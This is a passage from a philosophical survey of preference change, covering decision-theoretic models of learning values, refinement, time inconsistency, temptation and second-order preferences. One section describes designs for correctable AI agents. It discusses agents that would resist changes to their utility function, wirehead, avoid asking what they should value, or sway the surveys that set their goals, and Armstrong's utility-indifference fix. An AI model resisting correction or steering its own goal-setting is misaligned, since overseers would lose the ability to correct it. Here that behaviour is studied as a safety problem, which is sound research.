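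Cancellation extends this to any two lists of programs of equal length that, however the tests turn out, lead to the same actions equally often. If she ranks every program in the first list except the last at least as high as its counterpart in the second, she must rank the last program in the second list at least as high as the last in the first. For incomplete rankings, Blume and colleagues use a slightly stronger version in which the last pair may appear several times. The axiom implies transitivity and the sure-thing principle.

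They prove that an agent's ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when a set of probability–utility pairs represents it. This means that she ranks one program at least as high as another if and only if the first program's expected utility is at least as high for every pair in the set. If her ranking is complete, one pair is enough, and a state only has to specify which tests are true. If it has gaps, we can still use a single utility function, but each state must also include a completion of her ranking, a way of filling all the gaps that satisfies the axiom.

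Suppose the graduate prefers a research job to a teaching job, but cannot compare a job in industry with either. If we ignore ties, her ranking has three completions, each listed from best to worst:

- industry, research, teaching
- research, industry, teaching
- research, teaching, industry

Each completion is a state. We can give a job a utility of 2, 1 or 0 in each state according to its place in that completion, and use three probability functions, each certain of a different completion. Research has higher expected utility than teaching on all three, so she prefers it. Industry has higher expected utility than research on some and lower on others, so she has no preference between those.

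She does not average over the completions, so multiplying the utilities in one of them by 5 would make no difference. But the theory avoids the scaling problem only because it does not determine which job she should take, whereas Houlding's agent always gets an answer.

### Learning a fact and learning a comparison

Blume and colleagues use conditioning to represent both kinds of thing the graduate can learn. If she learns that a test came out true, she discards every probability function that gave it probability zero and applies Bayes's rule to the rest. Her new ranking is her old ranking of programs given that test, just as in Savage's theory.

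If she learns that she likes one option at least as much as another, she does the same with the set of completions that agree with this comparison. Her new ranking is the smallest one that contains both her old ranking and the new comparison and still satisfies cancellation, so she adds only what the new comparison implies. If she realizes that she would rather work in industry than teach, this rules out the third completion, but industry and research remain unranked. If she realizes that she would rather work in industry than do research, only the first completion is left, so she also prefers industry to teaching without having compared the two.

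The theorem requires a single utility function, and its states must combine test results with completions. The labels must also match the utilities, as they do in the example. If we swapped the labels of the first and third completions, we would still represent her original ranking correctly, but on learning that she prefers industry to research she would keep the wrong state. Blume and colleagues prove similar results for programs that include coin tosses, with an added continuity condition, and for outcomes such as sums of money. In the money version, she must be able to compare all sums and all lotteries over them, and rank them the same way whichever test is true. There must also be a best and a worst outcome.

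Whether discovering one's preferences is the same kind of thing as discovering a fact depends on how we represent the graduate. We could also describe her with a single state and three utility functions, one for each completion. The comparison would then eliminate utility functions without changing any probabilities. Both descriptions fit all her preferences. Blume and colleagues accept that their representations are far from unique. For example, if someone prefers one action to another, and would rather have the better action when a test is true than when it is false, any probability above 1/2 for that test fits those preferences. They also say that the language of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

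The completions also don't show whether she had a hidden ranking all along. In an earlier version of *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest that a set of utility functions may reflect someone's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. This description fits both a graduate who has yet to find out what she prefers and one who has yet to make up her mind.

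The updating rule can fill gaps in her preferences but can't reverse them. If she already prefers research to industry and we add that industry is at least as good as research, the old comparison stays, so the two jobs end up tied. To represent someone who comes to prefer industry after years of preferring research, we need a theory that lets her give up old preferences, such as Bradley's or Hansson's.

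### Splitting an option into finer ones

Blume and colleagues leave the question of how people become aware of new tests to later work. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study agents who clarify their values by drawing new distinctions. They use Jeffrey's theory, in which options are propositions that one can always divide further.

Suppose someone values a week by the sea at 5 and a week at home at 4, then asks herself whether she would go to the sea alone or with friends. She has replaced one option with two more specific ones, which London and Mohseni call a refinement. Before she thinks about it, she does not know what value or probability she will assign to each version, but she has a probability distribution over what she might conclude. An agent can also keep a catch-all option such as "do something else" and discover new options by refining it.

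Their main condition is the refinement reflection principle. If A is the original option, u₁ and u₂ are the values she will assign to its two versions, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities she will assign to them, it requires that

U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)]

The value she gives A today must equal the value she expects, on average, to give it after reflection, when she will see A as a mixture of its two versions. This is the averaging condition applied to reflection instead of evidence. The principle does not determine how likely A will seem to her afterwards, although she must not expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

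London and Mohseni compare their principle with preference awareness reflection, which the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed in 2021. Under that principle, agents should not expect their preference rankings to change when they become aware of something new. London and Mohseni say that their model satisfies this too, but that depends on whether "expect" refers to average values or to what is likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that reflection will lower the value of the sea to 3 and a 10% chance that it will raise it to 23. The average is 2.7 + 2.3 = 5, as the refinement reflection principle requires. If the value of staying at home remains 4, the sea is still better on average, yet the model allows her to think it 90% likely that she will come to prefer staying at home.

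### What reflection is worth

London and Mohseni prove that an agent strictly raises her expected utility by refining her best option, if refining doesn't itself lower her utility. In the simplest case, she expects to find that one version of the seaside week is worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she doesn't know which. If she doesn't reflect, she is equally likely to end up with either version, so the unrefined option is worth 5. If she reflects first, she can choose the version worth 8, so she gains 3.

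The general proof compares a maximum with an average. Let p be the probability of the first version given A, so that the principle becomes U₀(A) = E[pu₁ + (1 − p)u₂]. Whatever values she finds, the better version is worth at least as much as the mixture:

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ pu₁ + (1 − p)u₂

The two sides are equal only if both versions are equally good or the better one was certain anyway. London and Mohseni assume that she has a continuous distribution over the possible results of reflection, so these exceptions have probability zero. Averaged over all results, the left side is therefore strictly greater than U₀(A), which was the value of her best option. Her other options can only increase this average, because she can still choose one of them if both versions disappoint her.

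Refinement always has value because it gives her a choice she did not have before, whereas the free information in Good's theorem may be worth nothing to her. This holds only if she can choose between the refined versions. If she divides the seaside week into a sunny one and a rainy one, she learns how much the weather matters to her but cannot choose which one she gets.

The size of the gain depends on what she would have done without reflecting. In the example, she would have gone alone or with friends more or less at random. But people often commit to a broad plan and sort out the details sensibly later. If she thought she had a 90% chance of ending up with the better version, the seaside week would be worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to her before reflection, and reflecting would gain her only 0.6.

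Since thinking takes time and effort, London and Mohseni also consider a fixed cost for each refinement. If the gains shrink from one refinement to the next, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. With gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a cost of 0.5, she should refine twice. (Their formula for the stopping point would have her refine only once, because it counts the first refinement as number zero.)

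Refinement can also help someone who can't say how her values trade off against each other. Suppose she is wondering whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and scores her options separately for honesty and compassion:

| | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him a comforting lie | 2 | 6 |
| Tell him the truth | 9 | 3 |
| Tell him the truth bluntly | 9 | −1 |
| Tell him the truth gently | 9 | 7 |

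At first she sees only the first two options, and she cannot choose without deciding how much compassion she would give up for honesty. Once she divides the truth into a blunt and a gentle version, she no longer needs to decide, because the gentle version is both more honest and more compassionate than the lie. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma in this way if the person thinks it might reveal an option that is best on every score. The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, so it gives her no reason to think that such an option exists in her own case.

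### The arborist and the baker

London and Mohseni adapt a story from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange that both want. They see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. Any gain for one looks like a loss for the other, and neither thinks sharing is better than fighting. Then they consider what they want the orange for. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the zest from the rind. If the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, both do better than they expected to do by sharing or fighting.

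London and Mohseni claim that this is typical. In their theorem on zero-sum games, one player splits an action into two versions, each of which changes both players' payoffs by small random amounts that average zero. They conclude that both players gain on average at the best equilibrium of the new game. They exclude games such as chess and poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed, and assume the changes to the two players' payoffs are independent.

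The player who refines does gain, because she can use the version that is better for her, but the claim about her opponent is wrong. In matching pennies, for example, she wins 1 from him if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they do not. Both play heads half the time, and on average neither wins anything. If she then discovers two ways of playing heads, she uses the one that suits her better. This version is as likely to hurt him as to help him, since the changes to his payoffs are unrelated to the changes to hers. If it adds 0.2 to his payoff whatever he plays, his average payoff in equilibrium rises to 0.1, and if it subtracts 0.2, his average payoff falls to −0.1. Before she refines, his expected gain from her refinement is therefore zero.

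The result is the same if his two payoffs change by independent amounts from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, which the theorem allows. When the changes are small, the new game has only one equilibrium, so the players cannot switch to a better one. In their proof, London and Mohseni find that his average gain is zero to a first approximation. They then infer from the players' joint gain that he must receive a share, but this does not follow. On average, refinement makes the two players better off in total, but the whole gain may go to the one who refines.

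Their result on bargaining has a similar flaw. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose neither gets anything without an agreement, the fruit is worth 9 to the arborist and the rind 1, and the baker's values are the reverse. If they must divide both parts in the same proportion, each gets half of everything, worth 5. If they can divide the parts separately, each takes the part they prefer, worth 9, and the product of their gains rises from 25 to 81. With values of 6 and 4 instead of 9 and 1, each would get only 6. As London and Mohseni point out, the benefit grows as the two people's tastes diverge.

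They claim that both people gain on average whenever there is some chance that they weigh the parts differently. But suppose they are dividing a cake, and both like the icing and the sponge equally. The arborist's utility is the share of the cake she gets. The baker has not yet thought about how hungry she is. Her utility may also equal her share, or it may rise four times as fast until she has a quarter of the cake and then stay at 1. She thinks these equally likely, so before she reflects, they bargain using the average of her two possible utility functions:

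| | Baker's share | Arborist's utility | Baker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| After reflection, small appetite | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After reflection, large appetite | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After reflection, the arborist can expect (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, so she loses 0.125 on average. The baker gains the same amount. These figures would barely change if their tastes for icing and sponge differed very slightly, as the theorem requires, and the baker's appetite declined smoothly.

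The proof assumes that neither person can do worse than under the old division, because that division is still available. But the bargaining solution maximizes a product, which can rise even when one person loses. The claim does hold if utilities are proportional to the amounts received and nobody gets anything without an agreement, as in the orange example. The solution then gives each person at least half of what the whole orange is worth to them.

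### Have they learned about their values?

A critic could say that the arborist and the baker learned nothing about their values. He always wanted seeds and she always wanted zest, and they discovered only that they could peel the orange before dividing it. On this view, London and Mohseni's theorem is about noticing new options, which is useful but has nothing to do with uncertain preferences.

London and Mohseni argue that their two-player results show that refinement is more than learning facts. Extra information can make a player in a game worse off, because her opponent may respond to her having it, whereas refinement helps her even in games. But the critic can accept this contrast, because the player in the zero-sum game gains from having two versions of an action to choose from, and she would gain even if she had always known how much she valued each.

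We can test the objection by varying what the agent knows. Suppose the woman considering a week by the sea has always known that going with friends is worth 8 to her and going alone is worth 2, but has never asked herself which she would do, so she values the trip at 5. Once she notices the question, she can choose to go with friends, and she gains 3 without learning anything about her tastes. In the original example, she did not know which option would be worth 8. Noticing the question would not have helped her by itself, because each option was still worth 5 on average. The whole gain of 3 came from working out which one she would prefer.

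The critic is therefore right about the orange, at least as London and Mohseni tell the story, but the theorem also covers people who find out what they value. It gives the same gain of 3 in both cases because the proof uses only the final values of the two versions and what the unrefined option was worth. Even in the second case, she could be working out a fact about her friends, such as that they always quarrel on holiday, or discovering that she likes solitude more than she had thought. To tell these apart, we would have to separate her beliefs about what each week would be like from her ranking of weeks that she could already describe in full.

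## Foreseen changes of taste and the demand for commitment

The woman considering a week by the sea does not yet know what she will prefer once she has thought about it, but other people know what they will want later and would prefer not to get it. For example, a diner who wants to eat salad tonight may choose a vegetarian restaurant because she expects to crave a burger as soon as she sits down. Kreps's diner would not limit her options this way, because extra options never hurt her.

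### Strotz's problem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that someone who today makes the best plan for her future will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as she expected.

Suppose a woman has a restaurant voucher that she can use once in the next three months. The menu improves, so the dinner is worth 6 in the first month, 10 in the second and 16 in the third. She counts a pleasure in the current month at its full value and any later pleasure at half. Her valuations therefore change as time passes:

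| | Dinner in month 1 | Dinner in month 2 | Dinner in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued before month 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Valued in month 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Valued in month 2 | past | 10 | 8 |

At the outset she wants to wait until month 3, but in month 2 she will want to use the voucher at once. What she does depends on whether she foresees this and whether she can prevent it:

- If she is naive, she expects to stick to her plan. In month 1 she waits, because 8 is more than 6, and in month 2 she gives in.
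- If she is sophisticated, she knows in month 1 that she would give in a month later. Waiting is therefore worth only 5 to her, so she uses the voucher immediately.
- If she can commit herself, she swaps it beforehand for a voucher that is valid only in month 3.

Strotz called the naive planner a spendthrift. He called the sophisticated strategy consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. In this example, consistent planning leaves the planner worse off than naivety, at least by her original valuations, since she gets a dinner worth 3 instead of 5. But only the sophisticated planner sees any point in commitment, and she would give up as much as 5 to get the restricted voucher.

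The conflict comes from the way she discounts the future. In Strotz's model, the value at date τ of a plan is the sum (or, in continuous time, the integral) of the utilities at each date t, weighted by a discount function λ(t − τ) that depends on how far away t is. He proved that she will confirm her earlier plans whenever she reconsiders them only if

λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ)

for some constant k, so that she discounts all future dates at a constant rate. If the voucher holder halved the value of a dinner for each month of delay, the three dinners would be worth 3, 2.5 and 2 to her before month 1, and 6, 5 and 4 in month 1. All the values double together, so their order stays the same.

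A foreseen change in what someone wants is therefore not enough to cause a conflict. Strotz imagined giving extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. If the calendar date is his only reason, he gives champagne on that day the same weight in March as in September, and he does not disagree with his later self. The voucher holder does face a conflict, because she disagrees today with what she will want in month 2.

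She also isn't learning about a fixed taste, because her valuations violate the averaging condition. Today she prefers the third dinner to the second, but she is certain that in month 2 she will prefer the second. She violates dynamic consistency too, although she has received no news.

Strotz thought people committed themselves all the time. They joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explained why people did not do this even more. A voucher valid only in month 3, for example, is a gamble if the holder might be abroad then. People who fear temptation may also want flexibility, and the two motives can cancel out, so someone who is indifferent between a large menu and a small one may have both.

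### Hammond's potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond used the example of a potential addict to show how strange sophisticated choice can look to an observer. She can abstain from a drug, or try it and then either stop or become addicted. At first she most wants to try it and stop, and least wants to become addicted. But once she has tried it, she will prefer to continue.

If she is naive, she tries the drug and ends up with the outcome she originally liked least. If she is sophisticated, she abstains. Here is what she ends up with when only some of the outcomes are possible:

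| Possible outcomes | Result of sophisticated choice |
|---|---|
| Try and stop, abstain | Try and stop |
| Abstain, addiction | Abstain |
| Try and stop, addiction | Addiction |
| All three | Abstain |

No single ranking of the outcomes produces these results. The first three rows form a cycle, because trying and stopping beats abstaining, abstaining beats addiction, and addiction beats trying and stopping. In the third row she has to try the drug, so she makes her only choice after her taste has changed. The first and last rows alone also show the problem. She does not choose addiction when all three outcomes are possible, yet removing that option changes her choice from abstaining to trying the drug. An ordinary maximizer would not care about losing an option she was not going to choose.

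She can still rank the sets of outcomes she might leave open. She puts "try and stop" alone first, then "abstain" alone, and then addiction, with or without the chance to stop. This ranking makes her demand for commitment easy to describe, whereas Stigler and Becker's addict, who maximizes a fixed utility function, has no reason to restrict herself. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, points out that models of rational addiction fail to explain why addicts and potential addicts restrict their own options. He argues that models of internal conflict, unlike the rational models, also give a reason for policies that limit access to addictive goods.

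### Temptation and self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from a ranking of menus, as Kreps did, and replace his assumption that extra options never hurt. Their main axiom is Set Betweenness:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The combination of two menus is at most as good as the better menu and at least as good as the worse one. This also holds for someone without temptations, because she values the combined menu exactly as much as the better of the two.

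Gul and Pesendorfer derive the axiom from three assumptions about temptation: an option the agent does not choose can never make her better off, options can be ranked by how tempting they are, and only the most tempting option on the menu affects her. Suppose she would choose x from the combined menu, and x is in A. She could choose x from A alone with no more temptation, so A is at least as good as the combined menu. Now suppose the most tempting option on the combined menu is in B. She could choose anything in B from the combined menu with the same temptation, so the combined menu is at least as good as B.

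They also assume that her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it satisfies independence for menus of lotteries, as in Dekel and colleagues' theory. Together, these conditions hold exactly when there are two expected-utility functions u and v such that she ranks menus by

V(A) = max_{x in A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y in A} v(y)

The function u is her commitment utility, which ranks options when each is the only one available, and v measures how tempting they are. When she chooses x, self-control reduces her utility by the gap between the highest v on the menu and v(x).

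Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 3 and v = 1. The menus have these values:

- {salad}: (5 + 0) − 0 = 5
- {burger}: (3 + 1) − 1 = 3
- {salad, burger}: max(5, 4) − 1 = 4

She eats the salad from the larger menu, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 1. She would therefore pay to have the burger removed, even though she would not eat it. Strotz's planner would not pay for this, because she cares only about what she will end up with.

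If the burger's temptation rises to v = 4, the larger menu is worth max(5, 7) − 4 = 3, and she eats the burger. Resisting it would lower her utility by 4, which is more than the 2 she gains by eating the salad. Her choice switches when the temptation reaches 2.

In Dekel and colleagues' additive formula, this diner has one taste with a positive weight, u + v, and one with a negative weight, v. Her ranking of menus determines both tastes more precisely than it would in Kreps's theory. Suppose the menu's value drops from 4 to 3.95 when we replace the burger, which has v = 1, with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of a burger and a 10% chance of pizza. Dividing the drop of 0.05 by the 10% chance of pizza shows that pizza is more tempting than the burger by 0.5. If she sometimes resists temptation, then except in a few special cases u and v share a unit, and only their zero points are arbitrary.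 If she always gives in, we can rescale v separately, because only the order of temptations matters.

Set Betweenness is a restrictive assumption. Suppose temptations add up, so that resisting a burger lowers utility by 1, resisting pizza by 1.5 and resisting both by 2.5. If salad alone is worth 5, a menu with salad and a burger is worth 4, one with salad and pizza 3.5, and one with all three 2.5, which is less than either. Gul and Pesendorfer mention both this kind of case and random temptation, but exclude them to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that the axiom excludes too much of what temptation could explain.

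Independence is also open to doubt. In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2009) keep Set Betweenness but let each further unit of temptation be harder to resist than the last. Suppose the cost of self-control is the square of the gap in temptation, and we replace the burger with a coin toss between a burger and a salad. The gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the cost from 1 to 0.25, so the menu is worth 4.75. Independence would require a value of 4.5, because the new menu is an even mixture of {salad} and {salad, burger}.

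### Has her taste changed at all?

Gul and Pesendorfer claim that this diner's preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime. What she ranks are meals together with the menus they come from. With a burger at v = 4, her ranking is as follows:

| | Eats salad | Eats burger |
|---|---|---|
| Only salad on the menu | 5 | not possible |
| Only a burger on the menu | not possible | 3 |
| Both on the menu | 1 | 3 |

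In the morning she chooses the menu with only salad, to get 5. If the menu has both salad and a burger, she eats the burger, because 3 is more than 1. She can agree with the whole table at both times.

This is another case of keeping tastes fixed by describing outcomes more finely, as Stigler and Becker did. The finer description does not make the theory empty, because Set Betweenness still rules out some rankings of menus. But if she always gives in to temptation, the theory predicts the same choices as Strotz's, in which her taste changes.

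In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer ask how much an observer can learn about such a person from her choices between menus. Their key axiom, No Compromise, requires her to be indifferent between a combined menu and at least one of the two menus it combines. The diner who resists the burger violates it, because she values the combined menu at 4 and the separate menus at 5 and 3. For finitely many options, they prove that a complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies the axiom exactly when it has a representation like Strotz's. In such a representation, she maximizes some objective in each later period, possibly different from her present one, and today she picks the best of the plans she will carry out.

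Before month 1, the sophisticated voucher holder values a voucher valid only in month 3 at 8, one valid in months 2 and 3 at 5, and one valid in all three months at 3. Because she prefers the first voucher to the second, an observer can infer, without asking her, that she expects to use the second in month 2. The observer can also infer that she expects to use the third in month 1, because she prefers the second to the third. Gul and Pesendorfer draw the same inferences in an example with savings instead of vouchers.

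But these inferences are about her expectations, which may be wrong. The naive voucher holder values all three vouchers at 8, because she thinks she will wait in any case. She satisfies No Compromise, and her ranking looks like that of someone whose tastes never change. To detect her mistake, the observer also has to see what she does later. Gul and Pesendorfer test whether she is indifferent between a menu and the option she actually chooses from it. The naive voucher holder fails this test because she values the voucher for months 2 and 3 at 8 but uses it in month 2, and a voucher for month 2 only would have been worth 5 to her.

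Even a complete record of this kind cannot show whether her taste changes or is constant but includes a temptation she cannot resist. Her choices could count against Strotz's account, if she showed self-control, but they could not count in its favour. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) explain in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that their model covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate in finite settings, and also allows self-control.

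The two descriptions differ on whether commitment is good for her. For Strotz, "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", so a restriction that helps the morning diner may harm the lunchtime one, and we would have to weigh their interests as we would those of two people. If she only suffers from temptation, she is better off at both times without the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer count this clear verdict as an advantage of their description, but it is not evidence that the description is true.

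If a waiter offered at lunchtime to take the burger off the menu, her response might not show whether Strotz's description or Gul and Pesendorfer's fits her. She would refuse on Strotz's, but she might also refuse on Gul and Pesendorfer's, because the burger remains available and tempting as long as she can turn the offer down.

### What a demand for commitment is evidence of

A preference about outcomes is often enough to explain why someone pays to avoid a craving, even though she seems to have a preference about her own preferences. The voucher holder wants to have dinner in month 3, and she restricts her voucher because she would otherwise use it earlier. Her later taste matters to her only because it would keep her from having that dinner. She would also restrict the voucher if she expected a thief to use it in month 2.

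A person may approve of the taste she guards against. A reader with an early train to catch may leave her novel downstairs because she knows she would read until three in the morning. She wants to sleep tonight, but she doesn't want to love novels any less.

The diner who resists the burger is a harder case, because she eats salad with or without the commitment. She pays to avoid the temptation itself, so she cares about more than what she eats. But she could be paying only because resisting is unpleasant, like eating next to a road drill. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, v cancels out when the menu has only one option, so if she were certain to get a salad-only menu, she would pay nothing to lose her taste for burgers. A person who would still pay, because she does not want to be someone who craves meat, has a preference that the formula leaves out.

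Choices between menus are poor evidence for a second-order preference because they change the chooser's options but not her tastes. A better test would offer her a change of taste while keeping her meals and comfort the same. A second-order preference also need not lead to a demand for commitment, since a smoker may wish that she did not want cigarettes and still do nothing to keep them out of reach. On Ji's behavioural reading, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it. That makes a demand for commitment better evidence, but it also gives the voucher holder a second-order preference, although she cares only about when she eats.

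### An agent that is indifferent to the change

The agents discussed so far try to prevent the unwelcome changes they foresee, or the effects of those changes. A designer of artificial agents may instead want a machine that does not resist when programmers need to correct its utility function, and that does not manipulate them into correcting it.

Skalse and Shovelain describe the difficulty as a choice between two ways for an agent to judge a plan that would change its utility function. If the agent judges the outcome by its current function, it will resist attempts to change that function. If it judges the outcome by the function it will have after the change, it will "wirehead", which here means adopting a function that is easy to satisfy.

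The problem remains when an agent is uncertain which values are right. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Suppose it foresees that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its current uncertainty, so it does better by not asking.

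An agent that satisfied the averaging condition for its probabilities could not be in this position, because if it were certain of the answer, it would already value only cakes. Armstrong shows that the condition must also hold given any fact the agent might learn. But he does not know how to build such an agent, so he instead considers one whose utility function changes from u to v when it receives a signal.

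He assumes that the signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Let u→v be the event that it gets through and u→u the event that it is blocked. Before the signal, the agent maximizes u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. Afterwards it maximizes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + C

The compensating term is E(u|u→u) − E(v|u→v). It subtracts the v that the agent could expect after the switch and adds the u it could have expected had the signal been blocked.

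Suppose a machine packs apples, and its owners may send a signal that switches it to packing pears. It expects to pack 10 apples if the signal is blocked and 4 pears if the signal gets through. After the switch, its expected utility is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 (leaving out C), where −4 + 10 is the compensating term. This is the same as without the switch, so the machine has no reason to give up even one apple to block the signal or to bring it about. Collecting pears in advance would not help either, because if that raised the expected number of pears to 7, the compensating term would subtract 7 instead of 4. Once the switch has happened, the compensating term is a constant, and the machine packs as many pears as it can.

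The utility functions, or at least the amount of utility the agent can produce, must be bounded. Otherwise the expectations in the term might be infinite and could not cancel. The signal must also have some chance of being blocked, because E(u|u→u) is conditional on that happening. Armstrong remarks of a related design that setting such a chance to zero might interfere with the agent's reasoning about what would happen.

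If both conditions hold, Armstrong proves, the agent acts as a pure maximizer of u before the switch and of v after it. This has odd results. Before the switch, the machine plans as if the signal were going to be blocked. If it can pack 3 extra apples now or 5 next week, it waits, even if it knows that by then it will be packing pears and will never pack the extra apples. It would also destroy a whole orchard of pears to gain one apple, because the compensating term cancels the loss. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires such sacrifices but concedes that they may be undesirable.

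Armstrong notes other limits. The agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its utility function, and it might build other agents that lack such a mechanism. It also has no reason to find out what its values should be. Adding a preference for learning about them would upset the exact balance, though he thinks we could calculate by how much. The construction also does not help anyone choose a good v.

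Skalse and Shovelain think an agent of this kind should actively look for information that clarifies its utility function, which Armstrong's agent does not do. They suggest instead giving the agent one fixed goal, which is to maximize the limit of a sequence of better and better utility functions. The designers would specify the process that produces the sequence, but the agent would not know exactly what the limit is. It would then have a reason to learn about the limit and to resist any change that led away from it. In effect, this replaces the change of taste with learning about a fixed taste, as in Cyert and DeGroot's theory.

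Skalse and Shovelain admit that nobody has yet specified a process that certainly has a limit, let alone the right one. The agent would also need to be quite intelligent to use such a goal. If the process isn't allowed to gather new facts, it may lack information it needs about what people value. If it is allowed to, for example by running a survey, the agent could influence the answers and therefore its own goal.

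## Preferences over preferences

A demand for commitment shows what someone wants to do later, but it is poor evidence of what she wants to want. To describe that, we need a theory in which people can have preferences about preferences. Theorists use the phrase "preferences over preferences" for three things. A smoker may wish that she did not prefer smoking. A moral philosopher may rank whole preference orderings from the most generous to the most selfish. A shopper may want to buy a product only if its maker prefers to make good ones. Her preference is between options whose results depend on what someone else prefers.

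### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of wanting to want in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Sider summarizes its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually leads her to act. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

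A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it. The unwilling addict does have a second-order volition. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the desire to stay off it. When he takes the drug anyway, his will is not the one he wants, so Frankfurt concludes that it is not free. The wanton does not care which of his desires he acts on. In Frankfurt's view, he is not a person, because he has no second-order volitions.

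### Jeffrey's smoker

In "Preference among Preferences", Jeffrey gave this idea a formal treatment. The objects of preference in his theory are propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition too, since it is true of some people and false of others. It can therefore stand on either side of another preference. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences to make a third. If S is "I smoke" and A is "I abstain", Jeffrey's smoker has these two preferences:

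S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

The second line represents her wish to have the opposite preference. It does not contradict the first, because it compares two states of mind instead of two actions. The connective can be nested further. For example, if she thought she was being too hard on herself, she might prefer not to have the preference in the second line.

We can describe her in numbers using Jeffrey's theory of desirability. Suppose the four possible cases have these desirabilities:

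| | She smokes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 4 | 0 |
| She prefers abstaining | 2 | 8 |

Abstaining is miserable if she craves cigarettes and pleasant if she does not. She is 99% sure she prefers smoking, and thinks she has a 95% chance of acting on whichever preference she has. "I prefer abstaining" then has a desirability of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7, and "I prefer smoking" has 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 3.8. Yet "I smoke" has a desirability of about 4.0 and "I abstain" only about 1.3, so she prefers smoking.

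This conflict disappears if she is only 90% sure that she prefers smoking. "I abstain" then has a desirability of about 5.4, because abstaining would be good evidence that she does not crave cigarettes. She would therefore prefer abstaining, and her belief that she probably prefers smoking would be false. With these numbers, Jeffrey's description fits her only if she is more than about 95% sure that she prefers smoking.

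Some philosophers argue that the pattern is impossible for any minimally rational agent, because plausible assumptions imply that she prefers the preferences she actually has. One such assumption is that preferences matter only because of the actions they lead to. Smoking would then be worth 4 and abstaining 0 whatever she preferred. Preferring smoking would still be worth 3.8, but preferring abstaining would be worth only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, since it would usually stop her from doing what she now likes best.

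The smoker in the table avoids this result because abstaining is worth more to her when she does not crave a cigarette. To have a second-order preference that conflicts with her first-order one, she must care about the preference itself, or about some effect it has other than the action, such as peace of mind. This seems true of many smokers who want to quit. They do not look forward to abstaining while they still have the craving, but they would love to be rid of it.

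### When the smoker is certain what she prefers

Suppose she is certain that she prefers smoking. Then "I prefer abstaining" has probability zero, and calculating its desirability would require dividing by zero. Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions with positive probability, so under the theory she cannot have the second-order preference. But someone who is certain that she prefers smoking can surely wish that she did not.

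Jeffrey could reply that the smoker should leave some room for the possibility that she has misjudged her own preference. He thought that evidence seldom justifies certainty, which fits with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Any amount of doubt is enough, because "I prefer abstaining" has a desirability of 7.7 whether its probability is 1% or one in a million. But this reply rules out the difficult case instead of explaining it, and it is odd for her wish to depend on an unrelated doubt.

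We could also use hyperreal numbers to give "I prefer abstaining" an infinitesimal probability, so that she is as close to certain as possible that she doesn't prefer it. The desirability of "I prefer abstaining" would still be 7.7, while that of "I abstain" would be only infinitesimally above 0.

Ji avoids the difficulty by dividing the agent into two roles. Bob chooses from menus and Amy judges his choices, although they may be the same person. Amy ranks the choices Bob could make without assigning them probabilities, so it does not matter how sure she is of what he prefers. But this loses the connection between second-order preferences and Jeffrey's averages.

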